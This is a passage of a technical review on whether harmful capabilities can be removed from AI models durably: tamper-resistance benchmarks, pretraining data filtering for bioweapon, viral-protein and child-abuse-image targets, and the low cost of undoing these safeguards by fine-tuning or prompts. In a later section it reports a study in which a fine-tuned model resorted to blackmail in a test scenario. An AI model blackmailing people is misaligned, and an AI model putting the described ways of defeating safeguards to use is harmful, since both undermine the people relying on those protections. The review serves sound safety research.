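*TamperBench* reports a larger comparison of 21 open-weight models, with up to 8 billion weights, under nine kinds of tampering. It measures refusals, not hidden knowledge. For each model and kind of tampering, software tried 40 combinations of settings. It kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before tampering.

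Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 after at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The choice of attack made only a moderate difference, since six kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84. A few runs on models with 32 and 70 billion weights suggest that larger models are about as vulnerable.

Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released by the defences' own developers. The TAR model resisted best, lowering the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The model defended with CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, kept its general ability and was less harmful than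 the undefended model after benign fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 against 0.35. It did no better than the undefended model under malicious attacks. The other three defences, including circuit breaking, generally failed to reduce harmfulness.

*TamperBench* also applied seven defences to each of three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended figure on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. The other two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to about the level of guessing, yet attackers could still raise those models' harmfulness to 0.70 or more.

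Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. After this attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness was 0.56 without a defence and 0.07 with one called Booster, once the researchers had tuned its settings. This could be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning and can limit what customers do. Under the full-strength attack, however, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 with every tuned defence.

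Attackers may not need fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues found in May 2026 that simple attacks without it also defeat defences of this kind.

### Could better training still work?

Casper and colleagues argue that these failures do not settle whether training can make a model resist fine-tuning. Researchers have tried many kinds of tamper-resistant training, including pruning, special objectives and simulated attacks, but have not thoroughly compared them all in a benchmark. Developers could also run the training for much longer or start it during pretraining. Each existing method trains against a narrow class of attacks, so training against a more varied set might protect more broadly.

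Some evidence supports the last suggestion. ResAlign became far more resistant once its developers varied the simulated fine-tuning, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that they could patch particular weaknesses in TAR by training against them. But ResAlign's best results were against benign fine-tuning, and a patch protects only against attacks that someone has anticipated.

TAR simulated attacks of 64 steps during training, while Qi and colleagues used attacks of 1,000. Simulating 1,000 steps would take about 15 times as much compute per attack, and an attacker could still train for longer. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods applied after pretraining may be fundamentally unable to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply.

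## Does leaving the data out of pretraining work better?

Developers filter pretraining data to keep a model from learning a harmful capability at all, so that later fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to uncover. Filtered language models have resisted fine-tuning better than models treated with unlearning, with little measured harm to their other abilities. But the resistance is still modest in absolute terms. Undoing the filter costs an estimated $100 or less in computing for a language model with 6.9 billion weights and a protein model with 3 billion.

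### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

In the most thorough public test, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. To build their filter, they had a language model extract technical terms from papers close to the dangerous material and check each one for relevance, which left a list of 6,178. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms.

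A small classifier could then score the flagged documents to determine which ones to remove. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents, including papers that experts had sorted into dangerous and general biology. They set the removal threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they would rather lose harmless text than miss hazardous text.

The researchers compared a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more scientific and instructional text. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used the classifier to choose which flagged documents to remove, and removed 5.0% of all documents. Even when the classifier was run on the flagged documents from both stages, filtering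 took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models were trained on some text more than once to reach that total. The table gives their scores in per cent. The two biology columns use the corrected versions of WMDP-Bio, on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

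| Filter | Dangerous biology, options shown together | Dangerous biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the answer options were shown together, but almost none when the answers were scored separately. Some of the remaining advantage on the first test may therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model, did slightly better than filtering on the first test and slightly worse on the second.

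General ability hardly changed. The model trained with the weak filter had a higher average score, but almost entirely because of a 7-point rise on one reading test, so the average is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

The effect on related capabilities is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues report minor effects on their general tests, which include high-school and college biology. But most of what the filter removed was biomedical, public-health and virology papers. Their measure of benign biology leaves out virology, so it could miss the greatest loss.

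The filter also removed a lot of text unrelated to biology. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. Even with the classifier, the filter removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. O'Brien and colleagues regard such mistakes as an engineering problem that better classifiers can reduce.

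### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the target, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They did four runs on each model, two changing all the weights and two using low-rank adapters. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning much better than the models with circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over methods applied after pretraining.

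The difference was even clearer with unrelated fine-tuning. After equally long training on encyclopedia text, the filtered models showed no more knowledge of dangerous biology than before, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. One would expect this if filtering had kept the knowledge out and circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model still helped. The combination better resisted attacks on the model's internal activity and prompts that contained worked examples. Filtering alone does not prevent a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, but circuit breaking made the model worse at doing so.

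Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead researchers, said in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models* (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, calling 10,000 steps of further training "not a very large amount" and noting that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost.

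There are other reasons for caution. All four runs used the same learning rate, and Qi, Zloczower and their colleagues have shown how much such choices can matter. Rosati and colleagues separately use rescaled weights to challenge the idea that missing information guarantees slow relearning. The unfiltered model was also weak at biology to begin with. It scored 43% on the corrected questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size, scored 65%. An attacker who only wanted answers to these questions would get more correct ones by downloading Llama.

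O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's real difficulty may be finding good data. The WMDP datasets and test questions cost over 200,000 dollars to develop, and they cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material. Collecting the dangerous material itself could take more expertise, although nobody has measured how the effort spent on a dataset relates to the damage that fine-tuning on it can do.

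### Teaching false facts

Teaching a model false information might slow an attacker down more than leaving the true information out. Researchers at Anthropic had already changed a model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents, and O'Brien and colleagues tried to do the same for biological threats. They had a language model write two versions of the hazardous papers, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one with the details replaced by muddled high-school cell biology. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of pretraining.

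The false papers didn't work. They made relearning slightly slower on the multiple-choice test, but on the other tests they were more likely to raise the model's score than to lower it.

False papers shouldn't teach correct answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-like text helped the model exploit shortcuts in the questions. They also suspect that the errors didn't form a coherent false belief, because the language model had rewritten each paper separately. A more consistent set of falsehoods might work better, but on this evidence, leaving the papers out is simpler and more effective.

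### Anthropic's filter

Large companies also filter their data but seldom explain how. Stella Biderman, the senior researcher who proposed *Deep Ignorance*, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that they keep quiet because of competition and copyright concerns. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception. It compares six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

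The first test of the detectors used synthetic documents and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents a detector catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. A large language model prompted with a written policy scored highest, at 0.96, but running it on a whole pretraining collection would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94.

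Using the large model as a second check on the small one made the filter ineffective. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. If so, a detector's F1 score poorly predicts how well it will work as a filter, and the only reliable test is to train a model on the filtered data, which is expensive.

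With the small detector alone, accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7

or a third of the unfiltered model's lead. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or benign chemistry and biology. When they made the filter more aggressive, the main cost was in chemistry and biology, as one would expect of the target's closest neighbours.

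This is decent evidence that a mild filter can be selective, but the effect is small. The unfiltered model barely knew the material. The questions come from WMDP, where shortcuts can raise scores on the biology set, and the published figure is for one threshold chosen from several. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work, so their study provides no evidence about durability.

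### Removing words instead of documents

When a long, mostly harmless document contains one hazardous paragraph, a filter that accepts or rejects whole documents must either discard the harmless text or keep the hazardous paragraph. Keeping it can matter because a model can learn a good deal from short passages. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from quotations scattered through English documents.

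Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use this example to argue for filtering individual tokens. Their own models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they chose medicine as the target and biology as the neighbour to preserve. In the simpler of their two methods, the model minimises

−Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability it gives to the token xₜ after reading the tokens before it. The number mₜ is 0 if xₜ is a medical token and 1 otherwise. Take the sentence "The mayor cancelled the festival after an outbreak of cholera and refunded every ticket." The model learns to predict everything except, say, "outbreak of cholera". It still reads those words when it predicts the rest of the sentence, so it might learn something about them from their context. The stricter method, token removal, prevents this by also replacing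 the medical words with a blank marker.

The hard part is labelling billions of tokens. Rathi and Radford started with about 600 features that respond to medical subjects inside an existing language model. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly, then extended the label to adjacent tokens with a weaker response. These labels were good enough to train a small classifier, which could label the whole collection with little compute.

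One comparison of token filtering and document filtering used models with 521 million weights and removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. On multiple-choice exams, the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored near chance on two medical tests. Token filtering lowered their biology scores slightly and did not change their scores in other subjects.

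Rathi and Radford compare models of different sizes by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. After token removal, the 1.8-billion-weight model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

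A factor of 7,000 sounds enormous, but a model's loss falls very slowly as computation grows. Suppose the loss were proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. Then the two factors would correspond to losses

7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56 and 30^0.05 ≈ 1.19

times that of the unfiltered model. Token removal would still be far more effective, with a loss 56% higher instead of 19%, but the gap is nothing like the ratio of 7,000 to 30.

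Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. For comparison, they used RMU, the unlearning method that redirects internal activity. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. The ratio was 3 for the simpler method of ignoring medical tokens in the loss, and only 1.5 for document filtering. The last figure is far below the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues report for document filtering. The two studies differ in target, model size, unlearning method and measure of recovery, so it's hard to know which difference matters most. At least, the tenfold advantage doesn't hold for every kind of document filter.

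A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data. After the same refusal training, the model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal training only requires the model to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

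The method depends heavily on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter considerably weaker. Given enough computation, removing more tokens compensates for a poor classifier, but it also lowers performance on everything else. Medicine is probably an easy case, because it differs from the rest of the web much more clearly than dangerous virology differs from ordinary virology. Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument for dual-use information, because a classifier finds text related to the target, not necessarily the text that teaches the capability.

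Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that combining filtering with active suppression during pretraining raised the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to recover the capability more than twentyfold over filtering alone.

### Models trained without viruses

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation affects a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and some leave viral data out of the training set as a precaution. The developers of Evo 2, a similar model for DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In joint work with Princeton and others, the data company Scale AI reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such a model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

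Measuring how much a filter achieved requires comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues therefore trained both filtered and unfiltered models for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a UK AI Security Institute study published in October 2026. Their models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

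The filter selectively weakened the models on viral proteins. One test measured the rank correlation between predicted and laboratory-measured effects of mutations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. At 3 billion weights, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for others. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Filtering therefore had a larger effect in larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found for text.

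The filter's effect varied a lot between virus families. Retroviruses accounted for about three quarters of the measured drop in the models' ability to predict viral sequences, probably because the unfiltered models predicted them best. In the mutation test, retroviruses were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any effect. So the filter left neighbouring capabilities intact, but it didn't clearly remove the target capability for most kinds of virus.

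The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of data they had withheld. The table shows how much computation each one took to match the unfiltered model of the same size at predicting viral sequences. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The study gives the cost for the largest model, and the other costs are calculated at the same rate.

| Weights | Computation, exaFLOPs | Cost in US dollars |
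|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | about 1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | about 14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 47–79 |

Recovering the mutation predictions took even less compute, at 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs for the largest model. The models lost a little ability on other proteins in the process, but far less than they regained on viruses.

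Some of the lost ability also came back without any viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on mutation measurements for non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had learned no dangerous biology from ordinary encyclopedia text, but that text is much less closely related to the target than non-viral proteins are to viral ones.

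### Similar budgets, different verdicts

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as the most tamper-resistant safeguard yet. The budgets in the two studies are very close, so the disagreement does not necessarily mean that filtering works for text and fails for proteins.

A standard estimate of the computation needed for training is six operations per weight per token. For the 6.9-billion-weight language model, this gives

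6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 12.6 × 10¹⁸

or 12.6 exaFLOPs for the full 10,000 steps, against 14 to 24 for the largest protein model. Maiwald and colleagues make the same point in dollars. They treat the 10,000 steps as enough to undo the language filter and estimate that one such run costs about 50 dollars, if the attacker already has suitable data.

The two verdicts differ mainly because they rest on different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with unlearning methods that fail within several hundred steps, and by that standard it's a large improvement. Maiwald and colleagues judge it by whether an attacker can afford to defeat it, and almost anyone can afford the 80 dollars that takes. The second standard is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to release dangerous weights.

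Access to data is the most important practical difference between proteins and text. Protein sequences are mostly in the public domain, whereas useful text about a weapon may be scarce, scattered or secret. Neither team measured the effect of limited access, because both used nearly ideal data. Maiwald and colleagues trained on the withheld virus families, and O'Brien and colleagues used a collection that includes papers that the test questions came from. Both budgets therefore leave out the effort of finding and preparing the data, which could be close to zero for proteins and very high for some text.

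The breadth of the target probably matters too. Proteins in one family share patterns, so training on some of them helps a model with the rest. Facts about dangerous biology are less connected, and a model may have to be trained on each one. If so, broad abilities should be easier to relearn than scattered facts. Medicine is also a broad target, which would fit the small advantage of document filtering over RMU in Rathi and Radford's test. But nobody has varied the breadth of the target while holding everything else fixed.

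Finally, the budget depends on the performance an attacker has to reach. Both studies set that target at the performance of the same model trained on unfiltered data, which rises as models improve. Larger protein models learned faster from each step of fine-tuning, but they had so much more to regain that they needed a larger share of their original training data. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in language models, where the share shrank as the models grew. Extrapolating either result to a frontier model would be rash until this conflict is resolved. A budget of 80 dollars could grow into a real obstacle at that scale, but it would have to grow by several orders of magnitude to stop a well-funded group.

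### Filtering out a behaviour

These targets are all forms of knowledge or predictive ability. Filtering has worked less well on behaviours, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-weight models from another team, one trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the other, and it was considerably easier to manipulate with prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

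They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a developer can find and remove. A tendency to comply doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can learn it from almost any data.

Later work on fine-tuning data found something similar. Developers often train a model to imitate an earlier model's answers, and they might hope to prevent bad habits by deleting the answers that display them. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* reported that this often works surprisingly poorly. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers.) The researchers took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts with answers written by the more advanced Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model doubted that the year was really 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived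 test scenario. Both habits largely disappeared when the answers to the same prompts came from other companies' models instead.

The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect on the confusion about dates, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with another model's removed it. The results were the same for blackmail when the researchers deleted the 5% of prompts that involved role-play or replaced their answers.

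When the obvious examples are removed, the model apparently still learns the habit from the remaining answers. Those answers may contain milder versions of it, or they may suggest a general character from which the model infers how to behave. Google DeepMind lists seven hypotheses and has not settled on one. A third trait, expressing distress when a user repeatedly calls the model's answers wrong, depended much less on which model had written the training answers, so even these few behaviours don't share a single cause.

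Similarly, in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), an extra check on the meaning of the training examples failed to reduce the transfer of an unsafe behaviour from one model to another. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) warns that filtered data can still pass on a disposition of the model that generated it. Filtering individual tokens rather than deleting whole examples has limits too, since *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found it less reliable for broad, diffuse traits.

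These experiments don't directly test pretraining filters, because they involve fine-tuning models already pretrained on unfiltered text. Still, they suggest that knowledge and behaviour need different remedies. Leaving out papers on dangerous biology worked, and replacing them with false ones added no benefit. Gemini's habits changed only when the answers were replaced with better ones, not when they were left out. A model usually can't guess a fact it hasn't learned, but it will still behave in some way without an example to follow.

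## Can a forbidden result be assembled from permitted parts?

An image model can often combine things it has seen into something new. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) gives the example of a model that has learned about avocados and chairs and can draw an avocado chair, even if no training picture showed one. This ability makes image models useful, but it also makes removal harder when the target is a combination of harmless parts.

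Suppose a million training pictures include 70,000 of children, 20,000 of wine and 50 of children drinking wine. A developer who wants to prevent pictures of underage drinking could delete the 50, but the model would still learn about children and wine from the other pictures and might combine them. To rule that out by filtering, the developer would have to delete every picture of children or every picture of wine. Either choice would remove at least 20,000 pictures, nearly all harmless, and keep the model from learning a benign concept.

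How readily a model combines two concepts depends on the concepts and on how varied the training pictures were. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models on synthetic pictures of simple shapes. Four shapes and eight colours make 32 pairs. Models trained on 11 of them drew the right shape in 93% of pictures of unseen pairs, and the right colour in 94.5%. Shape and position were much harder to combine. Models trained on a quarter of the shape-position pairs drew the right shape in only 13% of pictures of unseen pairs, but models trained on three quarters did so in 100%.

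Adding more pictures of the same pairs didn't consistently help, but adding new pairs did. This suggests that a filter that deletes one combination may not work, because the model still sees each part in all the other combinations. The pictures were tiny and showed plain shapes, so the result may not hold for photographs.

### Filtering children out of image data

The most serious target of this kind is child sexual abuse material. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) explains that deleting such material from the training data is not enough, because a model that has learned from pictures of children and from adult sexual content may combine the two. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta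 and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

A developer could go further and remove all people. The developers of one earlier model did this and could not get it to draw any people, but few users would want such a model. Removing sexual content instead requires a definition, which is hard to agree on. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children, whom they defined as anyone under 18, including those who are drawn or only partly visible.

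For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers tested a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses. The filter removed children, and the glasses stood in for the other part of the combination.

They first compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children. The best found 94% of the child images in a test sample, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures of people that contained no child. It removed 27% of a collection of 2.3 million pictures, although only about 7% showed a child. Roughly three quarters of the removed pictures therefore showed no child, and nearly 10,000 pictures of children remained. At the same error rate, a collection of billions would still contain millions of pictures of children.

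Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on two collections, with and without the filter, and asked people to judge the results. The children in the filtered models' pictures looked at least six years older on average. But obtaining the proxy image from these models took only a few more attempts, and fine-tuning reduced that difference. In a separate test, fine-tuning taught a model a cartoon character created after its original training, so even a perfect filter would not stop someone who has the model's weights from adding a concept. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

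The filter also affected concepts that often appear alongside children. On both collections, the women drawn for "mother" looked older after filtering. On one collection, the model became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because every picture in that collection included a face and most faces in playgrounds belong to children. On the same collection, pictures of women and mothers looked more like paintings and less like photographs. The standard measure of overall picture quality mostly did not detect these distortions.

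A filter with fewer false alarms corrected two of the distortions on one collection but produced new ones on the other, including fewer recognisable playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues expect a model trained on a larger collection to draw the related concepts more easily, because more examples would survive the filter. They still expect some distortion, because a filter that removes young mothers more often than older ones changes what the model learns a mother looks like, however many pictures remain.

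The security results come from a proxy, so it is uncertain how far they apply to the real target. A child wearing glasses is a simple combination, and Sethi and colleagues' experiment shows that some pairs are much harder to combine than others. But commercial models learn from far larger collections and probably combine concepts better. The finding about detection doesn't depend on the proxy, because any filter for children has to detect them first.

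### Erasing only the combination

Filtering has to sacrifice one of the parts, but editing a trained model might not. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, propose a method called CoGFD for targets such as underage drinking. A language model first lists other combinations with the same meaning, such as boys and beer, because blocking a single wording would achieve little. Training then minimises

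α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(Σ D(cᵢ))

where m is the combination, the cᵢ are its parts and α sets the balance. D measures how far the edited model's noise predictions have moved from the original model's during the early denoising steps, when the main shapes in a picture form. The first term shrinks as the predictions for the combination move away from the original. The second grows steeply if the predictions for "children" or "wine" move too.

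Nie and colleagues compared CoGFD with five older methods on pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat drawn as a sketch. They trained each model until it produced neither the object nor the style when asked for the pair. They then asked for other pairs that included that object or style. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the shared part.

| Model | Same object, new style | Same style, new object |
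|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 |
| Concept ablation | 80.9 | 71.8 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4 | 89.7 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 |

SalUn removed the combination of object and style mostly by damaging the style, while Forget-Me-Not did more damage to the object. CoGFD kept both nearly intact, so removing a combination doesn't always require removing one of its parts.

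But Nie and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning brings the combination back. The edited model can still draw both parts and combine most things, so a small change to the model might reconnect them. Filtering out a part is less selective, but it removes something required to produce the combination. CoGFD also depends on the language model's list, which has to cover the many ways of expressing the same idea.

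### Facts that imply other facts

A similar problem arises in language models, since a forgotten fact can be inferred from others the model retains. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if it leaves this possible and deep if it doesn't. For example, a model made to forget that the Harry Potter characters Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the fact that they have the same parents.

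*Making LLMs Truly Forget* proposes a way to choose which supporting facts to remove. The method searches for chains of facts that lead to the target, weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, and finds the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny are siblings, and the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that he is Ginny's, 0.9 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's. All four facts have a total weight of 3.1. Removing only the two about Ginny would break both chains, with a total weight of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3.

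That is the most selective choice available, yet the model still loses two true and harmless facts. The method can break only the chains it finds, and according to the paper, one search may miss some. A broad subject such as virology could have a great many chains.

Even if a developer found them all, a user could supply a missing fact in the prompt. If the user told the model who Ginny's parents are, it could again work out that Ron is her brother.

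### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this limits every form of unlearning. Language models can learn from their prompts, an ability called in-context learning, so a user can put back what the developer took out. In symbols, if M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and x a question about the target,

M̂(added text + x) ≈ M(x)

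Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, by training a new model on data without tigers. The new model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes, so a user who explains that a tiger is a big striped cat can ask about tigers as before. The developer could remove stripes as well, but the model would then do worse on zebras.

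The model in this example never learned about tigers, so no unlearning method could have removed that knowledge more completely. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to control what a model does must also filter its prompts and answers. They expect those filters to be imperfect too, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context. Training the model to recognise forbidden subjects also has a drawback, because a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

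The argument is sound against any promise that a model will be unable to help no matter what the user types, but it is weaker as a reason to give up on removal. A user can explain what a tiger is in one sentence, but can't type in expert knowledge about a weapon that they don't have. The more specialised the missing knowledge, the more the user has to find elsewhere. Shumailov and colleagues report no experiment measuring this effort.

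### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested the easiest case for the user, in which the prompt already contains the answer. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers related to biological threats. An expert should be able to answer each question from memory, while a non-expert should find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They tested every model twice, once without the abstracts (closed-book) and once with them (open-book).

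The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on the closed-book test. O'Brien and colleagues report that these models did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstracts. The small remaining gap may reflect background knowledge that helped the unfiltered model interpret the abstracts.

Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text, largely prevented this. Models trained this way did badly even when the prompt contained the answer, and combining circuit breaking with filtering defended against both the closed-book and the open-book test. The disruption doesn't depend on whether the knowledge comes from the weights or the prompt, so it would presumably also hinder a biosafety officer who wanted a summary of the same paper.

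None of the defences, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge before the model can recall it. If the prompt already contains the text, fine-tuning only has to undo the circuit breaking, which usually takes far less training.

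The open-book test measures reading more than dangerous skill. The questions were meant to be trivial with the abstract in hand, and the test always supplied the right passage, with nothing misleading or contradictory added. A real search would often return worse material. The test also doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine several papers or help fix a failed experiment, which would matter more to a novice than answering questions about an abstract.

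O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for the text can also read it without a model, so the model adds little. This is convincing for facts that are easy to find and understand, but less so when the user has a technical paper and can't follow it, because language models are especially good at explaining difficult text. How much a filtered model would help such a reader is still unknown.

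The reply also depends on the user doing the searching. Many models are now agents that search the web themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, notes that tools such as web search can supply capabilities that training left out. A developer may therefore need to control what an agent can retrieve as well as what the model has learned.

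O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage in this for closed models. A company could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive biology papers only for verified researchers. It would still have to watch for other users pasting in such papers themselves. With open weights, the company could neither limit the papers to verified researchers nor monitor what users paste in, because anyone who runs the model controls its input.

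## Can pretraining itself make a capability removable or hard to learn?

A filter has to find the right documents before training starts, and the whole network can learn the target capability from any document the filter misses. Researchers have tried three ways to rely less on the filter catching everything. Localisation confines what a model learns about the target to weights that the developer later deletes. Active suppression repeatedly trains the model against the target during pretraining. Distillation trains a new model to copy the outputs of one that has already been through unlearning. In small models, localisation and distillation can come close to the durability of filtering. Active suppression can exceed it, although very little fine-tuning is still enough to undo the suppression.

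### Reserving weights for the target

Ordinarily, training on each text changes nearly every weight in the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which weights each text can change. The developer reserves part of the network for the target capability and blocks or weakens the updates that text related to it would make elsewhere. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part and briefly trains the model on other text to repair the damage.

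The first test of gradient routing used a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The target was any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total. Gradient routing removed more than filtering did when only some of these stories were labeled, even after fine-tuning on 64 of them, but filtering was more durable when all of them were labeled. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed to the reserved part of the model.

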